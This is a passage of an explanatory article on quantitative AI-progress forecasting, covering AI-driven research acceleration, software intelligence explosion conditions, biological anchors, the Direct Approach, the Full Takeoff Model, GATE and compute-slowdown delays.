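| Research labour has to increase | 4x to 9x | Cobb-Douglas with equal weights, and no extra experiment compute |
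| Labour needed after several months | About 10x | New ideas become harder to find |

For the second step, suppose training compute grows 4x a year and efficiency grows 3x. That is 2 and 1.58 doublings a year, or 3.58 in total. Doubling the total pace requires 7.17 doublings a year. If training compute still provides 2 of these, algorithmic progress has to provide the other 5.17, which is about 3.3 times its previous rate. If efficiency had been growing 10x a year, algorithmic progress would have to speed up 2.6 times. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.

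The third step squares that number because, with equal weights on labour and compute and no extra compute, the pace rises only with the square root of labour. Going 2.5 times as fast therefore takes 6.25 times the labour. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from April 2026, gives labour a weight of 0.55, which lowers the labour required to 5.3x. It also describes weights of 0.3 and 0.7 as somewhat plausible. The same calculation would give 21x for a weight of 0.3 and 3.7x for 0.7.

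These multiples apply to researchers who do everything faster, as if each had several days for every calendar day. Hiring more researchers would help much less. If λ is 0.6 for people working in parallel, going 2.5 times as fast would take about 21 times as many researchers.

The last step follows from β, because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner and the labour needed to maintain the pace keeps rising. Suppose λ is 1, and efficiency had been growing 3x a year but then grows 2.5 times as fast for six months. The labour required rises from 6.25x to about 14x if β is 0.5, and to about 32x if β is 1. Cotra therefore makes only a modest allowance for this effect by using 10x, and calls that figure very uncertain.

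Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12x, close to Cotra's result. But such reports can be badly wrong. In an earlier METR experiment, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

Estimates from earlier in 2026 were much lower. In April, Redwood Research guessed that AI had made Anthropic's staff about 1.55 times as fast, although Anthropic's own survey suggested 4x. In July, METR's Thomas Kwa based an estimate on Anthropic's report that each contributor was adding eight times as much code per day. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, the Cobb-Douglas form gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8x. The answer barely changes if coding and other work are moderate complements or substitutes. Kwa lowered the estimate to about 2.5x because AI may write longer code than necessary, or code of little value. Uplift may have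 risen fourfold between July and October, or one of Cotra's assumptions may be wrong.

Experiment compute is the most likely explanation. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company has a strong reason to give its researchers more compute when they become more productive. Accounting for this extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to below 50%. In Cotra's equation, if Anthropic had twice as much experiment compute as the old trend implied, the labour required in the third step would fall from 6.25x to about 3.1x.

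### Could AI keep accelerating without more chips?

Cotra warns that the acceleration could compound, and that naively extrapolating it gives superintelligence within a year. In a software-only intelligence explosion, AI would improve its own algorithms faster and faster without any growth in computing power.

Suppose AI does all of a company's research, and the amount of AI labour rises in proportion to A because better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers. With fixed compute and the Cobb-Douglas form, the growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λα−β). Progress accelerates if λα is greater than β. If λα is less than β, progress slows, because the growing AI workforce does not fully make up for new ideas becoming harder to find.

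Whitfill and Wu derive the condition for each kind of substitutability:

| Labour and compute | Condition for continued acceleration |
|---|---|
| Substitutes (σ above 1) | λ > β |
| Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) | λα > β |
| Complements (σ below 1) | β < 0 |

They consider the last condition implausible because it would require ideas to become easier to find as algorithms improved. A fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion on their own.

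If compute and research labour are complements, progress cannot keep accelerating forever, but it could accelerate greatly for a time. In the mild case above, it could become tens of times faster before a shortage of compute stopped the acceleration. Better algorithms might also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so that a fixed stock of chips could run more experiments. If this efficiency multiplies experiments and labour equally, acceleration requires only that λ is greater than β, even if the two are complements. The efficiency gain does not help if experiments have to match the largest models, because a company that uses better algorithms to build a more capable model also needs more demanding experiments.

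In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a report for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulate the process with the Cobb-Douglas form. Their simulation starts when AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast. By "software" they mean more than training efficiency. Any improvement as useful as doubling the number of AI researchers counts as one doubling of software. They assume that software has recently doubled every three months.

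| Quantity | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2x | 8x | 32x |
| r, or λα/β | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| λα | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Remaining improvement before software reaches its limits, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

Progress accelerates if r is above 1. Each doubling of software takes 2^(β−λα) times as long as the one before. At the median values, the first doubling takes about 11 days and the second takes about 3% less time. The second doubling takes 14% less time than the first if r is 3.6, and 37% longer if r is 0.4. The model also lowers r steadily as software approaches its limits. If r starts at 1.2, it falls to 1 about a sixth of the way to those limits, and progress then slows.

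Davidson and Houlden find a roughly 60% chance that AI would make at least three years of progress in one year, and a 20% chance of at least ten years. A year of progress means a year at the recent overall pace, and they attribute half of that pace to software. An initial eightfold speed-up in software progress would therefore bring four years of overall progress in one year, even if the speed-up never grew. The three-year result depends less on whether progress keeps accelerating than on how much faster research becomes when AI first takes it over.

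Their estimate of r relies heavily on judgement. They start with data on image recognition, where training efficiency doubled 1.4 times whenever the number of researchers doubled. They double this figure because better training also produces more capable AI researchers, then add an allowance for post-training, which brings it to 4. They lower it to 3 because the compute for experiments is fixed, and to 1.7 because there is no new, larger hardware to design for. Finally, they subtract 0.5 because ideas will probably become harder to find by 2030, which leaves 1.2. Without the doubling for capability, the median would be about 0.6, and progress would slow from the start.

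The limits of algorithmic progress are even less certain. Davidson and Houlden guess that training the first such AI would take 100 to a million times as much compute as a human uses to learn over a lifetime, and that algorithms could become 10,000 to 10 billion times more efficient than human learning. Erdil and Barnett, whom they cite, doubt that an explosion would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

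Forethought found in an earlier report that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which supports the case for an explosion. If AI can supply that effort and past returns continue, the feedback could more than offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. But past researchers had more and more compute, and some of their algorithms bring large gains only at increasingly large scales.

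AI may also speed up only part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues give an example in which two processes make up all the computing power a model uses, and AI can improve only one of them. If each uses half, even reducing one to zero would only double overall efficiency. AI is most likely to help first with work whose results a computer can quickly check, such as making existing models run faster. Progress could then accelerate for a while before stalling.

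They also propose a test that does not require σ. Doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points. If λ/β is 1, progress becomes self-sustaining only if a 4.5-point gain also doubles the company's research effort, which means roughly 15% more effort per point. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. If research effort had quadrupled over that period, the most that the company's survey suggests, it would have grown by only about 9% per point.

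A gain of 15% per point over all 16 points would have required about nine times the research effort. Even Cotra's tenfold increase in labour falls short, because with equal weights it raises research effort only by a factor of about 3.2. But most of the uplift probably came from the latest models, so an average since February 2025 understates the current strength of the feedback. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

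## How did the earlier compute-based models turn these inputs into dates?

The earlier models assume that a large enough training run would produce human-level AI. A forecaster estimates how much effective compute that run would need, projects how much developers could afford each year, and finds the first year in which they could afford enough. Nobody knows the required amount, so forecasters give it a probability distribution. The chance of human-level AI by 2040, for example, is the share of the distribution that lies below the effective compute affordable in 2040.

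Most of these models forecast transformative AI, which usually means AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote the best-known forecast of this kind in 2020. Cotra released it in *Draft report on AI timelines* and warned that the estimates were "very much in flux", but several later models build on its structure.

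Cotra first asked how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms. The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, so Cotra used it to estimate the requirement in six ways, which she called biological anchors. Epoch AI summarises them as follows.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median requirement | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 FLOP | 5% |
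| Neural network, short horizon | A network that computes as fast as the brain, with feedback after 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10^32 FLOP | 15% |
| Genome | A network that computes as fast as the brain, with one parameter per byte of the human genome | 10^33 FLOP | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 FLOP | 20% |
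| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 FLOP | 10% |

Cotra reserved the last 10% for the possibility that all six estimates are much too low.

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. A common estimate of the brain's speed is 10^15 FLOP per second, and 32 years is about a billion seconds, so one brain performs roughly 10^24 FLOP while growing up. Cotra's median is 10,000 times higher, because engineers' first designs are usually less efficient than nature's. A much lower figure would also imply that training runs of the time should already have produced transformative AI.

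For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode worm.

The three neural network anchors carry most of the weight. They assume that a transformative model would do about as much computation as the brain to process the same amount of experience. The requirement is then:

training compute = FLOP per second of experience × number of training examples × seconds of experience per example

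Larger models need more examples, and Cotra used machine-learning theory and experiments to estimate how many. The last term is the effective horizon length, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. One sentence may be enough for a model that answers true-or-false questions, while a model that has to run a company could need months. Cotra considered this the largest source of uncertainty, and the three anchors together cover a billionfold range of horizon lengths.

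### From the requirement to 2050

Cotra then projected how much compute developers could afford. *Transformative AI and Compute* describes three curves that grow exponentially and later level off.

| Input | Projection from 2025 | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025, doubling about every 2 years | 1% of the largest economy's GDP |
| Price of compute | Halves every 2.5 years | A millionfold improvement |
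| Compute needed, as algorithms improve | Halves every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor | A 10x to 100,000x improvement |

The spending limit is about twice the share of US GDP that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme took. Cotra thought a government or company might spend more on AI because of its economic and strategic value. The price projection includes a 144-fold improvement over about 20 years: 3x from better transistors, 6x from designing chips for AI, and 8x from cheaper production as chip designs stabilise.

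A simplified calculation shows how these inputs produce a date. In Cotra's revised figures for 2025, which Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, a dollar buys 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP, so a billion dollars buys a run of 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP. If spending doubles every two years, prices halve every 2.5 years, and algorithmic progress halves the compute required every three years, effective compute grows by a factor of 1.41 × 1.32 × 1.26, or about 2.35, each year. The medium-horizon median of 3 × 10^34 FLOP is about 8 million times larger than the 2025 run, and effective compute would reach it in 2044 at this rate. The original report assumed 6 to 14 times less compute per dollar, which adds two or three years.

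With all the anchors and limits included, the model gave an 8% chance that the necessary compute would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The calculated median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. Cotra thought the model probably overstated the chance of very early dates, because regulation or some unforeseen obstacle could cause delays, and probably understated the chance of late ones, because researchers would have decades to find an approach that did not rely on scaling up the methods of 2020.

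In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved the median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 and raised the chance of it arriving by 2030 to 15%. Progress had been surprisingly fast, and training with quick feedback seemed more likely to be enough to produce transformative AI. Cotra had also lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, so not all of the shift reflects new evidence about AI.

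### The superforecasters' inputs

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast risks to humanity and related trends. Eighty of them were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting competitions. About 30 of the superforecasters answered questions about quantities similar to the inputs of Cotra's model, and Hadshar ran the model with their median answers.

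| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP in 2025 | 7 × 10^17 FLOP in 2024 |
| Price of compute halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| That cost doubles every | 2.5 years on average | 8.4 years |
| Algorithms halve the requirement every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Resulting chance by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
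| Resulting median date | 2050 | About 2090 |

The superforecasters started with a training run about 150 times smaller than Cotra's and expected spending to grow much more slowly. They were more optimistic about algorithmic progress, but this made little difference, probably because Cotra's model limits the total gain from it.

The comparison is imperfect. The superforecasters forecast retail chip prices, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get. The superforecasters also forecast algorithmic progress for image recognition, which Cotra expected to be faster than algorithmic progress for transformative AI.

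The spending forecast was the least accurate. Doubling $35 million every 8.4 years gives about $300 million in 2050, but the most expensive runs already cost hundreds of millions in 2026. The largest run had cost more than $35 million by 2023, a year before the date in the question. Cotra's $1 billion for 2025 was too high, but much closer to the actual trend.

The superforecasters didn't believe Cotra's model either. With their inputs, it gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but they put the chance at 3.75% when asked directly. That question defined transformative AI as economic growth above 15% in a year, which helps explain the gap, since they gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070. They also gave growth above 15% only a 3% chance by 2100, which is inconsistent with their 3.75% by 2070.

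### What made Cotra's date too late?

Astral Codex Ten's February 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, compares Cotra's projections with later data. Cotra was close on the growth of spending and the price of compute up to 2025, but did not allow for training runs getting longer. The largest error was in algorithmic efficiency, which Cotra expected to grow about 30% a year. Later estimates put that growth at about 200% a year, or 3x.

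Cotra spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. The main source was an image recognition experiment in which the compute needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months, which means efficiency grew about 1.7x a year. Cotra lowered this rate because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test, but nobody can yet optimise directly for transformative AI. The argument was reasonable, but it made the estimate less accurate for language models, for which even the unadjusted rate would have been too low.

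Cotra also expected spending to grow more slowly from 2025, after a rapid rise in the early 2020s. By late 2026 there was little sign of a slowdown, since the leading developers' spending on compute was still growing 3x to 4x a year.

The simplified calculation gives a very different date with newer inputs. The largest known training run of 2025, Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If algorithms have improved 3x a year since 2020, matching that run with 2020 algorithms would take about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP. Astral Codex Ten estimates that effective compute has recently grown 10.7x a year, by multiplying 3.6x growth in compute by 3x improvement in algorithms.

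| Anchor | Requirement | Date at 10.7x a year from mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 10^32 FLOP | 2028 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | Late 2030 |
| Long horizon | 10^37 FLOP | 2033 |

At this rate, a 100,000-fold uncertainty about the requirement moves the date by only about five years, compared with more than 13 years at Cotra's original rate of 2.35x a year.

These dates depend on growth continuing. The run in late 2030 would need about 4 × 10^29 FLOP of actual training compute, twice what Epoch AI considered feasible by then in its 2024 study. The rate of algorithmic progress matters even more because it also changes the starting point. If algorithmic progress has been 2x a year since 2020, the medium-horizon date becomes late 2032, and if it has been 10x a year, the date becomes 2027.

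Astral Codex Ten argues that the strange anchors mattered less than critics thought. The very high and very low ones roughly cancel out, so using only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. The essay also says METR's tests rule out the short-horizon anchor because AI can already do tasks that take people hours. This second argument is less convincing, because METR measures how long a task takes people, whereas Cotra's horizon measures how much experience a model needs to get useful feedback in training. A model that learned mostly from quick feedback might still be able to do long tasks.

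Other critics doubted the method itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, distrusted the anchors and expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. That has not happened so far. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the elaborate model depended on one or two guesses, above all that chips would keep getting cheaper. Nostalgebraist was right that the model was fragile, but the guess that failed was the one about algorithms. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that Cotra used single values for uncertain growth rates. Using distributions would have given early dates a higher probability.

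The newer data correct the supply side of the model but don't confirm the anchors, because only the arrival of transformative AI could show how much compute it requires.

### The Direct Approach

In 2023, Epoch AI published the Direct Approach, a forecast based on a scaling law rather than a comparison with the human brain. It estimates how much compute a model would need to write a scientific paper that a human judge could not distinguish from an expert's work.

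The method starts with the formula for loss from Hoffmann and colleagues:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters in the model, D is the amount of training data, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to experiments. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The rest of the loss measures how much the model's text differs from human text. As this difference shrinks, each word gives the judge less evidence, so the judge has to read more to detect the model. The forecaster chooses how much text the model should be able to produce before the judge detects it, calculates the loss this requires, and finds the compute needed to reach that loss.

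Epoch AI's staff guessed that the text should be 2,000 to 222,000 tokens long, a range based on the length of scientific papers. They also guessed that a human judge would need about 53 times as much text as a perfect judge. With a text of 21,000 tokens, roughly the geometric mean of that range, the model would have to fool a perfect judge for about 400 tokens.

Imitating experts word by word is probably harder than necessary, so Epoch AI treats the result as an approximate upper limit. It then lowers the requirement by moving each value two sevenths of the way towards 10^25 FLOP on a logarithmic scale, a fraction chosen by judgement. For example, a requirement of 10^32 FLOP becomes 10^30, which is 100 times smaller.

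The published version gives a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and a median of 2029. An earlier version from the same year had a median of 2036. Among other changes, Epoch AI had raised its estimates of growth in spending and algorithmic efficiency. The model may still underestimate algorithmic progress. It starts from a rate of about 2.5x a year, taken from image recognition, and lowers it somewhat for transformative AI. Epoch AI describes the forecast as an illustration of what continued trends imply, not as its overall view.

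The Direct Approach avoids comparing computers with brains, but it assumes that low loss on internet text translates into the ability to do science. Later models derive the compute requirement from benchmark results instead.

### The Full Takeoff Model

In both Cotra's model and the Direct Approach, AI has no effect on its own development before it becomes transformative. Tom Davidson, then also at Open Philanthropy, removed this assumption in the Full Takeoff Model. His *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) divides work into many cognitive tasks and weights each by its share of what people earned in 2020. It defines AGI as AI that can readily do all of these tasks.

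"Readily" means that organisations could adapt their work to the AI within a year if they made it a priority, and that the change would be profitable. Davidson mostly ignores the cost of running the AI, because enough compute to match the brain's estimated speed already cost only about $10 an hour. But in the model, AI fully automates a task only if there is enough inference compute to replace everyone who does it.

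The model has two main thresholds. At the lower one, AI can do 20% of the tasks, and at the upper one it can do all of them. Davidson's best guess was that the upper threshold takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as the lower one, a ratio called the effective FLOP gap. Davidson estimated it partly from how AI's abilities improve with model size and how animals' behaviour varies with brain size.

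As effective compute rises from the lower threshold to the upper one, the model repeats the following steps:

1. AI becomes able to do more tasks, including tasks in AI and chip research.
2. Researchers concentrate on the tasks that remain, so total research input rises.
3. An idea production function converts this input into better algorithms and chips.
4. Investors see what AI could earn and spend more on chips and training.
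5. Effective compute grows faster, and AI can do still more tasks.

The second step has its largest effect just before full automation. Suppose every task is essential and AI does its share instantly. If AI does 20% of the work, people can concentrate on the other 80% and finish 1.25 times as much. If AI does 80%, they finish five times as much, and at 95%, 20 times as much.

The gap largely determines how long society has between AI that is clearly useful and AI that can do everything. If effective compute grows at a constant rate, the time to cross the gap depends only on that rate and the gap's size. The next table uses the original model's growth rate of about 2.5x a year and the 12x a year that later data suggested.

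| Effective FLOP gap | Years to cross at 2.5x a year | Years to cross at 12x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10x | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| 10,000x | 10 | 3.7 |
| 100,000,000x | 20 | 7.4 |

Automation and extra investment shorten these times. According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson estimates that going from 20% to 100% automation would take about three years, and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

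A wider gap makes the transition slower but brings AGI sooner, provided that the compute needed for AGI stays the same. Suppose AGI needs 10^36 FLOP. AI reaches 20% automation at 10^32 FLOP if the gap is 10,000x, but at 10^28 FLOP, many years earlier, if the gap is 100 million x. The AI then has longer to accelerate the research that leads to AGI.

Adding automation moved the median from Cotra's early 2050s to 2043, and a single run with Davidson's preferred settings gave about 2040. The model again assumed slower growth in effective compute than actually occurred. In 2025, John Crox reran the model with newer data and got an average date of about 2030.

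Faster growth in compute and algorithms, which Astral Codex Ten gives as the reason for the change, accounts for only about half of it, because Crox also lowered the requirement for AGI.

| Change to the model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| Davidson's original settings | About 2040 |
| Faster growth in compute and algorithms only | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement for AGI only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

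Crox estimated that the best AI of late 2024 had used about 10^27 effective FLOP and could do 2.5% of AI research tasks. Combined with Davidson's assumptions about the gap, this implied that full automation would need about 2 × 10^32 FLOP instead of 10^36. The growth rates came from data, but the 2.5% figure was a judgement, and Crox considered anything from 1% to 10% plausible. In Crox's fastest scenario, AI would automate every task by the end of 2026, which has not happened. The rest of the range is consistent with the AI Futures Project's summary that the updated model points to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

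The model also leaves out some delays, such as the wait for the next training run before developers can use a better algorithm in their leading models. It does not derive investment from the profits that companies expect, so the forecaster has to choose how fast spending grows before and after investors recognise AI's potential.

### GATE

Epoch AI tried to fill that last gap in 2025 with the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, or GATE. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), divides it into three modules:

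- The compute module turns investment into chips and into better hardware and algorithms. Better algorithms improve every chip already in use, while better hardware improves only new ones. Expanding chip production quickly costs extra.
- The automation module divides effective compute between training and inference. More training lets AI do more kinds of task, and more inference lets it do more work on each.
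- The growth module combines AI, human labour, capital and natural resources into economic output, part of which pays for the next round of investment.

An imaginary decision-maker who controls the whole economy, called a "social planner", decides how much to invest. Each year the planner divides output between consumption, AI and ordinary capital to maximise the value of present and future consumption. In the default version, the planner knows exactly how much compute is needed for automation and what automation will be worth.

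This makes the planner invest heavily right away. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that in the default run, the planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 24% of world output. Workers earn around $50 trillion a year worldwide, so bringing full automation forward even slightly is worth trillions. Actual AI investment was only approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026.

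In the default run, the world economy also grows 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. More generally, Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) reports growth of 2 to 20 times the usual 3% a year during automation, with most tasks becoming automatable within two decades even under conservative assumptions.

In GATE's default run, economic growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks. A simplified version of the model shows why. GATE combines tasks using a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function with ρ = −0.65, so the remaining human tasks limit output. Even so, if AI did 30% of tasks in unlimited quantities and people moved to the other 70%, total labour output would rise about 2.5x, which is about 20% a year over five years. If displaced workers never found other work, it would rise only about 1.7x.

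Epoch AI built three optional additions to make the results less extreme. In the first, developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, so they invest less. In the second, investors are unsure how much work AI can ever automate. In the third, displaced workers cannot move to other tasks. The first two together reduce initial investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still far above the actual level. With all three, the economy grows 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and growth still passes 30% a year around full automation.

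Potlogea and Ho conclude that today's investment may be too low, but concede that investors may know something the model leaves out. The model's investment is so far from actual investment that the second explanation deserves at least as much weight.

Some of the factors that GATE omits would slow growth if they were included. The model assumes that AI software can replace people in every task, although many tasks also need robots. This probably makes its results least reliable near full automation, when physical work would make up more of what remains. Including other factors, such as technological progress outside AI, would speed growth up. GATE also cannot represent a software-only intelligence explosion as usually described, because in the model algorithms could improve that fast only if the whole economy grew more than 1,000% a year.

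In a review published by Epoch AI, an economist praises the model's separate treatment of hardware and software but questions other parts. The model fixes how much people and AI complement each other, although AI that starts by assisting experts may later supervise or replace them. The reviewer also asks how the model would change if automation created new tasks for people, and why larger AI models should need less inference compute for a given task. The model also assumes that a planner controls the whole economy, which makes it harder to study taxes, subsidies and the risks that AI companies impose on others.

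With GATE's median settings, AGI arrives in 2034, according to the AI Futures Project. Epoch AI says such results depend on the model's assumptions and are not its own forecasts. It also warns that the software sometimes fails to find the best investment plan, and advises users to check whether a surprising result holds when they change the settings slightly.

GATE is harder to correct with new data than the earlier models. Crox could replace Davidson's growth rates with observed ones, but in GATE the planner chooses how fast investment grows. To match actual spending, a user would have to add obstacles to investment until the planner's spending fell to the observed level. Potlogea and Ho warn that this can amount to forcing the model to produce the answer the user wanted.

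## How much would slower compute growth delay AI progress?

If compute grows more slowly after 2028, AI will reach subsequent milestones later than current trends suggest. In November 2025, Whitfill and colleagues estimated this delay and concluded that the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve that of the time horizon.

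### Why the growth rates could be proportional

Their model starts from the equation Y = F(AC), where Y is the time horizon, AC is effective compute, and F can be any smooth function. Algorithmic efficiency, A, follows the idea production function, but with experiment compute, E, as the only research input.

The derivation has four steps:

1. Suppose a 1% rise in effective compute lengthens the time horizon by γ%. Effective compute is A × C, so the growth rate of Y is γ × (growth rate of C + growth rate of A).
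2. In the long run, the growth rate of A is (λ/β) × the growth rate of E.
3. If a developer always divides its research and development compute between training and experiments in the same way, C and E grow at the same rate as the total. The growth rate of Y is then γ × (1 + λ/β) × the growth rate of total research and development compute.
4. Both Y and compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, and λ/β is a constant, so γ must have been constant too.

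A constant γ means F is a power law. If the power law continues to hold, the growth rates stay proportional. The second step ignores a transition period, but this lasts only months when compute is growing this fast.

For example, if compute grows 4x a year (two doublings) and the time horizon doubles every seven months, slowing compute growth to one doubling a year would make the time horizon double every 14 months. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 6.2 doublings longer. The table shows when AI would reach one-month tasks if compute had grown at each rate from August 2025.

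| Growth in compute | Time horizon doubles every | One-month tasks at 50% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 4x a year | 7 months | Early 2029 |
| 2.5x a year | 10.6 months | Early 2031 |
| 2x a year | 14 months | Late 2032 |
| 1.5x a year | 24 months | Late 2037 |

Compute growth falls to 2.5x once the leading developers use most of the world's chips, and to 1.5x once spending also stops rising.

### The test on two model families

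The power law can be tested by plotting models' time horizons against their training compute, with both on logarithmic scales. If the law is correct, each family of models that share the same algorithms should form a straight line, and the slope should be the same for every family.

Whitfill and colleagues tried this with the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. They estimated the Qwen models' time horizons from benchmark scores and measured the Llama models directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does. They fitted a single slope to 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of family and benchmark. The shared slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906).

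The lines levelled off among the largest models. One likely reason is that the larger Llama 3.1 models had too little training data for their size. Adjusting for this raised R² to 0.949, but the lines still levelled off slightly.

The forecast assumes that γ stays constant. As a check, the researchers let γ fall as compute rises. This raised R² to 0.972, although a more flexible equation always fits at least as well. With a falling γ, slower compute growth delays one-week tasks by seven years instead of two. If returns to compute are diminishing, the main forecast would understate the delays.

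Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test decisive, since it covers only two families. It is also only about the shape of F. The lines would be just as straight if researchers contributed as much to algorithmic progress as experiments do, so the test can't support the more controversial assumption that experiment compute is the only input.

### The forecast from OpenAI's spending plans

The forecast is based on OpenAI's history because more data was available on its compute and time horizons than on any other company's. The figures for OpenAI's spending come from tax filings and Epoch AI's data, and they exclude inference. Converting them from dollars to FLOP meant guessing which chips the company used, what it paid for them and how well it used them.

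Some of the spending figures are also ambiguous. For 2024, Epoch AI used press reports of $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, but the $1 billion was spread over "multiple years". A constant error in the spending figures would not affect the forecast, which uses only growth rates. But the relationship between those growth rates is based on one company, and other developers may get more or less from additional compute.

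The researchers projected future compute from OpenAI's forecast of its spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025 under the headline "OpenAI's $350 Billion Computing Cost Problem". They assumed that FLOP per dollar would keep improving at its past rate, and that after 2030 compute would keep growing at the rate projected for 2029 to 2030. On this path, compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then slows.

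With slower compute growth, AI would be able to do one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. Reaching 80% reliability on those tasks would be delayed by seven years, and reaching 50% reliability on one-week tasks would be delayed by two.

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress needed to reach them has to happen after compute growth has slowed. For simplicity, the next table assumes that growth slows once, at the start of 2028.

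| Date on the old trend | Delay if growth halves | Delay if growth falls to a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2028 | None | None |
| Start of 2029 | 1 year | 3 years |
| Start of 2030 | 2 years | 6 years |
| Start of 2031 | 3 years | 9 years |

On the long-run trend, AI reaches one-month tasks about a year later at 80% reliability than at 50%. If growth falls to a quarter of its old rate, that gap grows to about four years, so the delay is about three years longer at 80% reliability than at 50%. This matches the difference between the four-year and seven-year delays in the forecast.

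OpenAI has raised its spending plans since then. In February 2026, it gave investors a target of about $600 billion for compute by 2030. A private presentation from July put the figure at $856 billion, though it may include infrastructure that the February figure left out (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Another estimate is $750 billion (Hess, 2026, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*). The Decoder reports a projection of $665 billion for training and running models, with nearly $440 billion of it for training.

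These totals don't show how fast spending would still be growing in 2029 and 2030, so they cannot replace the original projection in the model. Having more compute would bring milestones forward even if growth later slowed just as much. If OpenAI had twice as much compute as planned when growth fell to 1.5x a year, it would reach each later milestone about 21 months earlier.

Developers could also partly offset a slowdown by changing how they use their compute. If final training runs take 10% of research and development compute, raising their share to 20% doubles training compute and cuts experiment compute by only a ninth. With Whitfill and colleagues' values for γ and λ/β, this would eventually make the time horizon about 1.3 times as long. This one-time gain equals about nine months of progress if the horizon is doubling every two years.

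### Could research labour make up for missing compute?

The most serious objection is that the model excludes any contribution from AI systems that do research, and therefore excludes a software-only intelligence explosion. Whitfill and colleagues say that their results apply only until such an explosion begins.

In an appendix, they add human researchers to the model using the Cobb-Douglas form, with a weight of 0.67 on labour and λ/β of 0.95. If OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6x a year while compute growth halved, the growth rate of the time horizon would fall by about 45% instead of 50%. Adding labour changes the result so little because training compute still counts directly towards effective compute, and staff numbers grow much more slowly than compute. They also argue that a compute slowdown would probably come with slower hiring, since the same investment pays for both.

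AI could increase research labour much faster than hiring does. The same equation gives an idea of the effect:

growth in effective compute = 1.31 × growth in compute + 0.64 × growth in labour

All three growth rates are in doublings per year.

| Growth in research labour | Effective compute if compute grows 4x a year | Effective compute if compute grows 2x a year | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6x a year | 3.1 doublings | 1.7 doublings | 43% |
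| 10x a year | 4.7 doublings | 3.4 doublings | 28% |

If AI made research labour grow tenfold a year, progress with slower compute growth would still be slightly faster than it was with human researchers and full compute growth. This is probably too optimistic, because the Cobb-Douglas form lets labour replace compute without limit. AIs doing research also need chips to run, so a compute slowdown would slow the growth in research labour too.

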